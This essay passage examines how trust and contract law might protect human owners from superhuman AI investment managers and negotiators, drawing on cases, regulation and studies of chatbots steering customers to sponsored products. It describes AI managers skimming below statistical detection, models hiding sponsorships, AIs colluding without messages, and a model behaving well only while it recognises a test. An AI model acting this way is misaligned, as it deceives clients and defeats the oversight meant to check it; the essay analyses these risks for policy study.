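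The model law also requires a trustee with special skills to use them. By that standard, a manager with superhuman skill would have to use it for its client. Courts usually decide what a skilled person should have done by asking others in the same profession. Here the expert witness would have to be another AI of about the same ability, and if it were built on the same model, it might defend the same mistake. A court could instead check the manager's records of what it considered, but a very capable manager could write convincing records for almost any decision.

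A beneficiary can consent to a conflict of interest if she knows all the important facts and nobody has pressured or misled her. She doesn't need to follow every step of the manager's reasoning, just as a patient can agree to an operation without knowing how to perform it. Anyone can weigh a disclosure such as "My maker earns $50 if you buy this." Informed consent is harder if the contract lets the manager trade with its maker whenever it judges that the trade will benefit her, because she would be agreeing to rely on judgements that she can't assess.

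Current models have trouble with care even on tasks that people can check. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models giving investment advice relied mainly on the customer's stated attitude to risk. They took little account of how much the customer could afford to lose, how soon they would need the money and how easily they could get at it. A retired widow and a young surgeon who both said they enjoyed risk might therefore get much the same portfolio. Letting the models search the web helped only partly. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on financial tasks, and all did badly on fiduciary alignment and disclosure. The researchers could write down what a good answer looked like, but nobody could do that for a manager better than any human expert.

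### How long a skim can stay hidden

Suppose a manager secretly takes a fraction d of a client's money every year, so that her returns are slightly lower than they should be. She compares them with a benchmark, such as an index fund. Even an honest manager's returns differ from the benchmark by chance, and investors call the standard deviation of the yearly difference the tracking error, s. Averaged over T years, the difference has a standard error of s/√T. The skim stands out when it is twice as large as that:

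d = 2s/√T, so T = (2s/d)²

If the skim is 1 per cent and the tracking error is 5 per cent, T is (10/1)², or 100 years.

| Yearly skim (d) | Tracking error 1% | Tracking error 2% | Tracking error 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | 4 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 4 years | 16 years | 100 years |
| 0.5% | 16 years | 64 years | 400 years |
| 0.25% | 64 years | 256 years | 1,600 years |

Even these times are optimistic, because after T years the skim still goes undetected about half the time through luck, and about one honest manager in 44 looks just as bad by chance. Checking monthly instead of yearly doesn't help, because detection depends on the length of the record, not the number of readings.

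A smaller skim also takes more in total before it stands out. With a tracking error of 5 per cent, a skim of 2 per cent a year stands out after 25 years, when the client has lost 39 per cent of what she should have had. A 1 per cent skim stands out after 100 years, when she has lost 63 per cent, and a half per cent skim after 400 years, when she has lost 86 per cent. In the earlier calculation, losing 1 per cent a year to AIs cut the human share of wealth from 90 to 33 per cent in a century, which is as long as one client would need to become suspicious of a skim that size.

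A very good manager can skim from the client and still pass this test. If it beats the benchmark by 2 percentage points a year and keeps the extra return, the client gets the benchmark return. She does as well as she would have with an index fund and may be satisfied. But trust law would give her those 2 points, and without them her share of total wealth falls behind the manager's.

A regulator can check a manager better than a single client can by pooling accounts. If 100 clients' results vary independently, one year of data from all of them is as informative as 100 years from one. AI managers would make such data easy to collect. However, copies of one model may buy the same shares on the same day, so their clients' results would tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between clients' results were 0.5, even a million accounts would reduce the time needed only from 100 years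 to about 50.

### Audits, benchmarks and custody

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, introduced the term "credence qualities" for qualities that a buyer can't judge even after using the product. A driver whose car runs well after a repair doesn't know whether the mechanic needed to replace the part. Similarly, in a field experiment in Athens, Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues found that taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Darby and Karni argued that the wish to keep customers limits such fraud but doesn't eliminate it, because checking costs money. An investment manager's client sees her returns, but not what a loyal manager with the same skill would have earned.

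A closely matched benchmark makes checking much faster because it reduces s, the tracking error. If an index fund normally stays within 0.1 per cent of its index, its manager can't skim even 0.1 per cent a year for more than about four years without standing out. But tracking error also roughly measures how much freedom a manager has to use its judgement. An owner who hires a brilliant AI for its judgement has to accept a large s, so she gives up most of her ability to check it.

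Auditors can avoid the statistics by checking records instead of returns. A payment from the client's account to the manager's is visible the day it happens, provided the records are true. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud, sent his clients statements of trades that his firm had never made. His firm was also supposed to hold their securities, and a tiny accounting practice signed the accounts. In 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule, requiring surprise inspections of many advisers who control client assets and extra checks where the adviser's own group holds them. With an independent custodian, the manager can order trades but can't simply withdraw the money.

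A custodian wouldn't notice a manager that trades at slightly bad prices. Suppose it sells a bond worth $100 to a friendly buyer for $99.80, and sells the whole portfolio at the same discount five times a year. That costs the client 1 per cent a year, and every transaction looks normal. An auditor could catch this quickly by comparing each sale with other trades in the same minute, but nobody could do that for a building or a private company, which may change hands once in ten years.

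For such assets the old ban on self-dealing is more useful, provided someone can find out who is behind the buyer. When the manager is a person, an investigator looks for links such as a company owned by the manager's brother or a bank account shared with the buyer. Two AIs might favour each other because they are copies of one model, or because they have learned to, as Dou and colleagues' trading programs did without exchanging messages. In either case, an investigator might find no payment or agreement between them.

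### Schwab's cash

The clearest case of software failing its clients involves a fairly simple program called a robo-adviser, which asks customers about their age, goals and attitude to risk, then invests their money automatically. Charles Schwab, a large American broker, launched one in 2015 and advertised that it charged no advisory fees and no hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the program kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank and lent out. The bank kept the difference between the interest borrowers paid and the interest it paid clients.

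Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. Its own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would leave them with less money for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads, Filings* (2022) reports that six days earlier a judge in California had dismissed a class action claiming that the large cash holdings breached the company's fiduciary duty. Schwab continued to offer the service. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, the company urges customers to understand the role of the cash, and how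 Schwab earns income from it, before they enrol.

Suppose a portfolio held a tenth of its money in cash that earned 4.5 percentage points a year less than the rest. The client would lose 0.45 per cent a year, and with a tracking error of 2 per cent she would need about 80 years of returns to be confident that the loss was not due to chance. A Schwab client could see from her statements how much cash she held, but only Schwab's internal analyses showed what the company knew about its effect. The software followed instructions from people at Schwab, and the evidence against them was in their own files. An AI that chose the amount of cash itself might leave no such analysis, or leave one that gave a respectable reason.

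About $52 million of Schwab's payment was its gain plus interest, and the other $135 million was a penalty. Ignoring lost reputation, those amounts would not deter a firm that expected regulators to catch it less than about 28 per cent of the time, because it would still profit on average. If a court only takes back the gain, as in *Keech*, cheating is profitable on average whenever there is any chance of escaping detection, and most skims in the table above would have an excellent chance.

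### Whose side does a chatbot take?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when a company's interests conflict with a customer's. Each of 23 models worked as an assistant on a flight-booking site, with hidden instructions that asked it to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it to. When a customer wanted a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent.

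The models recommended the expensive ticket 64 per cent of the time to customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job, compared with 49 per cent for poorer customers. When the customer could afford only the cheap ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one in 21 per cent of trials on average.

Telling a model to be loyal did not reliably work. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, most moved toward doing so, though many fell well short. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually moved toward favouring the sponsor instead, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time.

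The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. But when a customer asked to book a particular airline and the model mentioned a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured customers more than most models did in the first test, failed to disclose it 98 per cent of the time. Under trust law, this failure would be a serious breach if the assistant were a fiduciary. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a secret commission paid to an agent belongs to the client.

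But these assistants were not fiduciaries. A travel site's chatbot is closer to a shop assistant than to a trustee. The models were also following a hint from the company that ran them. The results are therefore evidence that an assistant may serve whoever writes its instructions, but they don't show a model pursuing gains of its own.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two from OpenAI, and found similar behaviour. They also found that customers can easily defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent, and OpenAI's from 53 per cent to zero. It works because the flights differ mainly in price. The table wouldn't help a customer who can't tell whether its numbers are right, such as the buyer of a structured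 note.

In a harsher test, a customer described money trouble to an assistant whose sponsors were payday lenders, which make short loans at very high interest. The open models promoted such a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search that would also have counted warnings against the lenders, but they judged from a sample of 30 replies that such warnings were rare.

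Disclosure did little to protect customers in an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored". The search engine put sponsored books near the top, and 22 per cent of its users chose one. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to pick a sponsored book, 61 per cent did. When people were also warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those was labelled, 56 per cent still chose one. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, 41 per cent chose a sponsored book, and people were much less likely to identify the promoted books.

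The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so few people were harmed. Most of those who preferred their book to a $1 bonus stood by that choice after learning the truth. But the result weakens the case for relying on consent, because these people knew about the conflict, understood it and followed the advice anyway.

Software is much easier to check than a human manager in one respect: an auditor can run the same model thousands of times and change only the sponsor, whereas no one can replay a human trustee's decisions with and without a bribe. If a sponsor raised the rate at which the model recommended a product from 50 to 60 per cent, about 200 runs with the sponsor and 200 without would be enough to show the difference at two standard errors. Those runs could take an afternoon, while finding a skim in one client's returns could take a century.

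Such tests can still go wrong. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored-recommendation rate of 4.7 per cent, when the earlier results implied about 65. The model they used as a judge had run out of its allotted text before giving verdicts, and their program counted every missing verdict as unclear. Companies also change their models. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 per cent of Maier and colleagues' trials, while the original study implied 71 per cent, and they suspect that OpenAI had altered the model in between. A more capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The auditor also has to know about a conflict to switch it off, which is possible for a sponsor written into the instructions but not for an aim that the model acquired in training and nobody has noticed.

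### Who owes the duty when software decides?

The law in most places puts the duty on the firm offering the service. American investment advisers are fiduciaries under a 1940 law, and SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that this includes robo-advisers. The standard is looser than in *Keech*, because an adviser may generally keep a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent after full disclosure. Brokers, who sell products, must meet the best-interest standard. A company that only develops a model and supplies it to an adviser usually owes the adviser's clients no fiduciary duty. It is less clear what the developer of a general chatbot owes someone who asks it whether to sell her house. Consumer law gives her some protection. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites a 2015 FTC policy that treats advertising as deceptive if it misleads people into believing it is impartial.

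In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on how brokers and advisers use predictive analytics, including AI. As Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains, the rule was meant to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors for the firm's benefit and at the investors' expense. Firms would have had to look for conflicts of interest in their use of it and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm ahead of the investor. Disclosing a conflict would not have been enough, so the proposal was closer to the eighteenth-century ban than to ordinary American securities law. Firms objected that the rule defined the technology so broadly that it could cover a spreadsheet, and that clients should be free to accept conflicts they understood.

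The SEC announced in June 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal along with 13 others. According to Swan and Appelman's *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025), any further attempt would need a new proposal and another round of public comment. Two of the other withdrawn proposals, listed in Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025), would have made managers easier to check. One would have strengthened the rules on safeguarding client assets, and the other would have regulated how advisers outsource their work. Outsourcing matters here because most advisers will probably rent their AI from another company.

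Britain has no separate fiduciary code for AI managers. A firm that advises through software must meet the same suitability rules as one that advises through people, and the Consumer Duty also applies. Senior managers are personally accountable for the parts of the business they run, so a regulator can question someone when a model goes wrong. Since 2013, Britain has also banned commissions from product providers on most retail investment advice, which removes a conflict of interest instead of just disclosing it to the customer.

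Under a 2017 EU regulation, an investment firm that uses an automated system is just as responsible for checking that its advice is suitable. Portfolio managers in the EU can't keep commissions from third parties, and neither can advisers who call themselves independent. The EU's AI Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk but does not list investment advice.

All these rules assume a firm with staff whom a regulator can question, money to pay compensation and a licence it can lose. If AIs could own property and offer their services directly, as Assadi and also Salib and Goldstein propose, a court could order an AI to hand over its profit, as Lord King ordered Sandford to do, but the court would first have to discover the breach.

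### Building the duty into the system

A court usually acts after a manager has betrayed its client, so several writers want developers to build loyalty into AI from the start. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI Loyalty*, call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, reveals those that remain and puts the user's interests first. They point out that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers have to serve their clients' interests, while AI systems doing similar work don't. They discuss ways to encourage loyalty, from market forces to strict regulation.

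Users would presumably prefer a loyal assistant, but they can't easily judge its loyalty even after using it, so market forces alone may not reward it. A company could advertise loyalty while selling recommendations and lose few customers, because few would notice. The e-book experiment also suggests that minimising conflicts of interest would protect people much more than disclosing them. An outside auditor could run the paired tests described above and certify loyal companies, giving them evidence to show their customers.

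*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns the legal duty into a design procedure. The designer works out where the system will be used, who its principals are and what is in their best interests. The system should then be loyal to those interests and as careful as the setting requires. The procedure also gives auditors a checklist. It partly answers the problem of consent, since the system has to serve people's interests even when they haven't understood what they agreed to.

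The hard step is deciding what somebody's best interests are. Trustees already face this problem when a widow receives a trust's income and her children will inherit the capital. The trustee must choose between high-yielding bonds, which favour the widow, and shares in growing companies, which favour the children. The law requires impartiality but gives no formula. An AI manager's designer also works for a company, whose interests may conflict with the client's. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online platforms should be fiduciaries for their users' data, but Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the platforms' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from exploiting that data. An advertising company that offered a fiduciary AI would face the same conflict unless the law put the user's claim first.

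O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a broader proposal in *Law-Following AI*. AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts could commit fraud and other wrongs on somebody's orders, so the paper argues that developers should design these agents to obey the law even when the person giving orders doesn't want them to. The agents would have legal duties without being legal persons with rights of their own. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal forms that resemble this and asks whether alignment with the law is technically feasible. Training an agent to behave lawfully while people are watching might not be enough, because the main concern is a manager that skims from its client undetected.

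If such training worked, it would be especially useful in a manager, because the manager has facts that the court and the client lack. Lord Hardwicke's trustee could hide a fraud from everyone else, but he would know of it himself. An agent that obeyed the law could still do whatever the law allows, including drive a hard bargain with an owner who was not its client. As a fiduciary, it would also need to apply vague standards such as prudence. A developer could test whether a system follows a rule like the one in *Keech* before releasing it, by offering it a client's property on tempting terms thousands of times and counting how often it bought. To test for prudence, the developer would need to know what a prudent manager of that ability would do.

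## Would ordinary humans count as legally incapable beside superhuman minds?

A trustee's duties protect an owner whose property someone else manages, but not a farmer who signs away his own field. The farmer's main protection, if he has any, is the law on legal capacity, the power to make binding decisions. Many legal systems make this power depend on mental capacity, the ability to decide, and courts can often undo the contract of someone who lacked it. If AIs became far better than people at judging deals, a healthy adult might be as badly outmatched as a person with dementia is by a dishonest car dealer today. Courts could hold her to her contracts or treat her as legally incapable, and she could lose wealth either way.

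### A test that ignores the other side

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to take a particular decision at a particular time. She is unable to decide if she can't do one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- remember it, if only for a short period
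- use or weigh it in reaching a decision
- communicate the decision by any means

The impairment can be temporary, such as a concussion. Because the test applies to one decision at a time, a woman with dementia may be able to buy her lunch but not to sell her house. If she can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures, she counts as understanding the information. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires assessors to presume that people have capacity and to take all practicable steps to help them decide. Nobody may conclude that a person can't decide merely because her decision is unwise.

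Suppose a healthy woman signs a contract whose effects over thirty years only an AI could work out. The information she must understand includes the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of signing and of not signing. A court would probably take that to mean consequences an ordinary person could foresee, which she could understand. Even if it meant consequences the AI could foresee, she would still have capacity, because nothing is wrong with her brain.

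American law reaches the same result. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of contract law that judges and professors wrote and courts often follow. Section 15 lets a person cancel a contract if mental illness or defect left her unable to understand it in a reasonable manner. She can also cancel if she understood it but could not act reasonably, provided the other side had reason to know of her condition.

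New York's highest court took this approach in 1969 in the case of Grace Ortelere, a teacher on leave for severe depression. She chose a pension that paid the maximum during her life and left nothing to her husband, and she died about two months later. She had understood the scheme well enough to send the pension board detailed questions. The court held that her husband could still challenge the choice, because her illness might have left her unable to act sensibly on what she knew and because the board knew she was ill.

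The other side's intelligence plays no part in either test. A person has the same capacity whether they sign a contract with the country's best lawyer or with a fool. But the requirement of an "impairment" might not protect people for ever, because what counts as an impairment depends partly on what people need to do. Dyslexia, for example, is a disability only where people have to read. If everyday life came to require abilities that only machines and surgically enhanced people had, doctors might start to call the lack of them a disorder.

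### Doctrines that compare the two sides

Two other doctrines do depend on the relationship between the parties. Undue influence lets a court cancel a gift or contract when one person used a position of trust or power to overcome another's free judgement. Unconscionability, the ban on grossly unfair bargains, usually applies where one side exploited the other's weakness.

English judges presume undue influence in some relationships, such as between solicitor and client, if ordinary motives don't easily explain the transaction. The person who benefited then has to show that the other decided freely, for example after independent advice. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave about £7,000 to its head. The judges thought she could originally have had the gift cancelled, although nobody had deceived her. But she sued about six years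 after leaving, and most of the judges held that this was too late.

An owner who had relied on one AI for years would have a good case for the same presumption, but independent advice could weaken it. A human solicitor could explain the document but could not say whether the deal was wise, and the AI could still point to the solicitor's letter as proof that she decided freely.

Where the parties have no such relationship, courts look for signs of pressure. In a 1966 California case, school officials had visited a teacher at home after he had gone some forty hours without sleep and persuaded him to resign. The signs the court listed included an unusual time and place, several persuaders against one person, a demand to finish at once and the absence of advisers. An AI that chatted pleasantly with an owner every evening for three years would show none of these. In Hackenburg and colleagues'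 experiments, the AI persuaded people largely by supplying more facts than a human could, and a court would have trouble calling that improper.

The leading Australian case on unconscionable dealing is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). Giovanni and Cesira Amadio, Italian immigrants in their seventies who read little English, guaranteed the debts of their son's building company and mortgaged a property as security. They thought their liability was limited to A$50,000 and would last six months, but it had no limit, and the bank later demanded about A$240,000. The bank's manager knew the company was in serious trouble and had reason to think the couple had misunderstood the document. The High Court released them from the guarantee and mortgage.

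Under *Amadio*, the weaker party must have a "special disadvantage", something that seriously affects her ability to judge her own interests, and the stronger party must know enough about it to make the deal unfair. The stronger party must then prove that the deal was fair. Justice Mason said he added the word "special" because a mere difference in bargaining power was not enough. In 2013 the same court refused to help Harry Kakavas, a gambler who had lost A$20.5 million at a Melbourne casino. The casino knew its games better than he did and had worked hard to bring him back, but the judges found that he could still decide rationally whether to gamble.

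The American counterpart is *Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams, who supported seven children on $218 a month, bought household goods on credit over several years from a store in Washington. A clause in small print spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. She had paid about $1,400 of $1,800 when she defaulted after buying a stereo, and the store sought to take back her earlier purchases as well. The appeal court ruled that a contract could be unconscionable if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether hers was.

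Judges have mostly declined to adopt a broader rule. In 1975 Lord Denning, an English judge, proposed that courts relieve anyone who accepted very unfair terms because of a serious inequality of bargaining power. The House of Lords saw no need for such a principle in 1985, partly because Parliament had passed laws to protect weaker parties. Canada's Supreme Court has gone furthest. In *Uber Technologies v Heller* (2020), it held that a bargain is unconscionable if one party could not adequately protect its own interests and the result was improvident, even if the stronger party did not know of the other's vulnerability. The driver who brought the case earned a few hundred dollars a week, and his contract required him to pay about US$14,500 in fees before he could have a dispute heard.

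A human facing a superhuman negotiator would arguably meet the Canadian test of inequality every time. She would still have to show that the bargain was bad, and a judge can tell that only by comparing it with something. In *Heller*, the comparison was with the driver's wages. In a 1969 New York case, it was with the ordinary price of a freezer, $300, when the buyers had been charged $900 before interest. The farmer who sold his field for $50,000 received a normal price for farmland, and the court looks at the deal as it stood when he signed.

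Courts would also let smaller overcharges stand. If AIs overcharged all human owners by 10 per cent on a fifth of their wealth each year, the owners would lose 2 per cent of their wealth a year. If human and AI wealth otherwise grew equally fast, the human share would fall from 90 to about 12 per cent in a century, though no single price would shock a judge. In much of Europe, judges may not consider whether a consumer paid a fair price, as long as the contract stated the price plainly.

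The *Amadio* rule looks more promising, because it would make the AI, as the stronger party, prove that the contract was fair. But the rule applies only when the weaker party has a special disadvantage, and a weakness that every human shares is hardly special. If courts decided that being human was enough, every AI would have to justify every contract with a person to a judge who could not check the justification. Judges might then accept any well-argued defence, or accept none, in which case humans would effectively lose the power to make binding contracts with AIs.

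### Wikler's argument

So far the law favours the healthy adult in one sense: she keeps her rights, whatever happens to her money. The philosopher Daniel Wikler doubted that she could be sure of keeping them. He first raised the problem in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the ordinary term of its day for people with mild intellectual disabilities. If people of average ability may restrict the less able for their own good, he asked, why may the gifted not restrict the average? He returned to the question thirty years later in "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement", a chapter about a future in which some people, but not others, have had their intelligence increased. The argument has four premises:

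1. Society may restrict people who cannot manage its ordinary tasks, to protect them from serious harm.
2. Whether someone can manage depends on how hard the tasks are, and society decides that.
3. The majority may arrange society to suit its own abilities, even if some people then can't cope.
4. A majority with enhanced intelligence would have the same right, and could create a society too complicated for everyone else.

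The enhanced could therefore restrict the rest, just as the rest now restrict people with intellectual disabilities.

Wikler illustrates the second premise with a person who does not seem dull on certain farms but becomes so when she moves to the city, though nothing in her mind has changed. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes the example at length. Wikler thinks society should leave such people as much freedom as is compatible with protecting them, but he denies that anyone has a natural right to self-determination that rules out every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented. He answers "In a word: yes" to the question of whether the enhanced would be within their rights to take away everyone else's, assuming that they meant well.

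The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, gives a political version of it. People generally think they may set up democratic institutions that some disabled adults cannot understand and that children may not take part in. Douglas suggests one might similarly think that "superenhanced" beings, able to cooperate in far more sophisticated ways, might have the right to replace these institutions with their own, even if ordinary humans could no longer take part effectively. Douglas counts this among the possible harms of enhancement.

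But majorities do accommodate people who need help. Many countries require ramps, subtitles and plain-language forms, and the majority pays for them. One reader of Hanson's post complained that warning labels on candles and hot coffee force everyone to live with precautions designed for the least sensible. A society that does this for its less able members has accepted an obligation to keep some tasks easy, and a cleverer majority would have the same obligation. Meeting it might cost much more, however. If a financial system that only AIs could follow would double everyone's income, keeping one that humans could follow would mean giving up that gain.

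Wikler's argument also depends on a majority that already has the political power to rearrange society. AIs could outnumber humans, since software is easy to copy, but their intelligence would not settle whether they could vote or hold office. Owners could lose their wealth to AIs in the market long before anyone proposed putting those owners under guardianship.

### How much ability is enough?

The usual reply, which Wikler himself took seriously in 1979, is that competence is a threshold. Someone who can judge the speed of a car can cross the road as safely as a physicist can. If most adults have enough ability to manage their lives, cleverer people have no greater right to choose for themselves and no right to choose for others. On this view, ordinary humans would remain competent beside superhuman minds as long as life did not become harder to manage.

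According to *Weak transhumanism*, Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancement could not raise anyone's moral status, or how much their interests matter in themselves, above that of ordinary persons. If he is right, the interests of AIs would not count for more merely because they were far more intelligent than people. That would not settle who may sign a contract, since a child has the same moral status as an adult but fewer legal powers.

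The threshold reply works well for tasks whose difficulty does not depend on other people's abilities, such as paying the rent on time. Much of an owner's life consists of such tasks, and she could stay above the threshold for them however intelligent others became. The reply works badly for contests such as selling a field to a railway company, where the difficulty depends on what the company knows. In those, she would be competent enough to have rights but far less competent than she would need to be to keep her money.

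Michael Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future*, answers Wikler from classical liberalism, which puts individual freedom ahead of other people's ideas of what is good for us. He argues that classical liberalism lets the competent restrict the incompetent for their own good, but does not let the enhanced restrict people of normal ability. People of normal ability are still competent, however far the enhanced surpass them, so the enhanced gain no authority over them.

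Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains that John Stuart Mill, the classic source for this tradition, did not extend his objection to paternalism to children and thought it right to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if he didn't know about the danger and there was no time to warn him. Mill assumed that a warning would normally be enough. If an AI could see that a contract would ruin an owner in twenty years but could not explain why in terms she could follow, she would be like a man on a bridge whom nobody can warn. A liberal could say that the AI should tell her it expects disaster and then let her decide. That keeps her free, but it also makes it easy for a dishonest AI to frighten her out of good deals.

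Hanson, an economist, asked whether paternalists who think their better judgement justifies running other people's lives would accept having their own lives run by future people with greatly enhanced minds. The question is hard for anyone who relies on superior judgement alone, such as an expert who wants to forbid a risky investment because she understands it and the public doesn't. It is easier for someone who accepts the threshold, because she can defend guardianship for a man with severe dementia and refuse it for herself, though she would still have to explain why the threshold falls just below her.

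The law already sets some thresholds for legal competence by convention. England lowered the age of legal adulthood from 21 to 18 in 1970, though the judgment of eighteen-year-olds had not suddenly improved. The law can also treat competence as a matter of degree. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating it as all or nothing, and favours limited guardianship, in which a person loses control only over the decisions she cannot handle. If the law treated human owners this way beside smarter AIs, they might keep control of their spending but not of the sale of a company.

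### Owning things without being able to give them away

Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, divide competence into two rights that people usually treat as one. The first is a power to change one's own claims, for example by giving something away or consenting to an operation. The second is a claim that others not interfere, for one's own good, with one's decisions. A toddler may own his toys but has neither right, so he cannot validly give them away, and his parents decide for him.

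They argue that these rights depend on different abilities. The power to change one's claims requires only the capacity to value things. They take this idea of valuing from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who says that a person who values something thinks she is right to want it, ties it to her sense of her own worth, and cares about it for reasons other than the experience it gives her. The claim against interference requires the greater capacity to be responsible for one's decisions.

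Bromwich and Millum give the example of Medhi, an invented patient with moderate dementia and leukaemia. He has given blood for years and wants to do so again, but he cannot remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma long enough to compare them. Under a widely used American test, he would be incapable of consenting because he can't reason about the options, which Bromwich and Millum think is absurd. He has also been invited to join a trial of an experimental drug. He believes it will cure him, although the trial's purpose is to find out what the drug does to the body. Here it seems right to stop him from deciding alone. On their account, his caregivers can recognise that he has the power to consent and still step in to protect him.

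They write about dementia and childhood, but the distinction also helps with AI. A healthy owner still values things and is still responsible for what she does, so she would keep both rights beside a superhuman mind. A contract that no human could understand might be an exception. Much like Medhi with the drug trial, she could agree to it but would hardly be responsible for the result. Blocking that contract would then wrong her less than blocking an ordinary purchase. But whoever decided which contracts no human could understand would also be deciding how much of her property she still controlled.

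### Legal capacity for everyone

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006 and since joined by most countries, offers a way to avoid debating who is clever enough to have legal capacity. Article 12 says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and that countries must give them access to the support they need to use it. It also covers their equal right to own and inherit property, control their own finances and borrow money.

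The committee that monitors the treaty gave this a radical reading in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014). It said that poor decision-making, real or supposed, is never a reason to take away a person's legal capacity, and that tests like the English one discriminate against disabled people. In its view, countries should replace guardians with supported decision-making, in which people the person trusts explain the choices, help her express her wishes and carry them out. If her supporters still can't tell what she wants after serious efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests.

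Some places had already moved in this direction. In British Columbia, an adult can appoint a representative to help with routine finances even if she could not make an ordinary contract. A second person must often monitor the representative. Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018. Australia and Canada, by contrast, declared when they joined the treaty that they understood it to let others decide for a person in some circumstances.

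Critics think the committee went too far. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015) that the committee's reading could harm the people it was meant to help, including patients who refuse treatment because they are severely ill. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather made a similar case in 2018 and proposed keeping tests of capacity while adding support. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggested that "will" should mean a person's lasting values and "preferences" should mean what she wants now. If a woman had always meant to leave her house to her daughters but suddenly wanted to give it to a new friend, her will and preferences would conflict. On his account, others could sometimes follow her will over her preferences.

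Universal legal capacity would block Wikler's conclusion, since a person's rights would no longer depend on her ability. The treaty's wording helps less than it seems to, because it promises disabled people equality with others, and they would still be equal if every human being lost the power to sell a house to an AI. The most useful supporter for an owner dealing with superhuman minds would be another such mind. The treaty requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, but nobody yet knows how to enforce them on a superhuman supporter. Full legal capacity also would not reduce the owner's losses, because she would be bound by whatever she signed even if her supporter was disloyal.

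### Binding, cancellable or in somebody else's hands

The alternative to binding people is to treat them like minors, whose contracts are generally voidable, meaning that the minor can cancel but the adult on the other side is bound. In *Halbman v Lemke* (1980), a boy in Wisconsin had paid $1,100 towards a used car when its engine failed, and he cancelled the purchase. Vandals later damaged the car beyond repair, but the state's highest court let him recover all his money in return for whatever was left of the car.

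Under a rule like that, the farmer could have returned the $50,000 and taken back his field once the railway's route became public, so the company would have had to offer him something close to the field's real value from the start. But the rule would also have made it harder for him to sell to anyone else.

Suppose the field is worth $50,000 to the farmer and $55,000 to a neighbour who can farm it more cheaply. In a year it will be worth $15,000 more or $15,000 less to each of them, with equal chances. If a sale is final, any price between $50,000 and $55,000 suits both. But if the farmer can cancel at the end of the year, he will return the money and take back the field when its value has risen, and leave the neighbour with land worth $40,000 to him when it has fallen. The neighbour therefore can't offer more than $40,000 without losing money on average (ignoring the year's harvest and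 interest). A farmer who could return the money might accept that price, because he would also have the right to cancel. A farmer who needed the money for a hospital bill could not return it, so he would have sold his field for too little.

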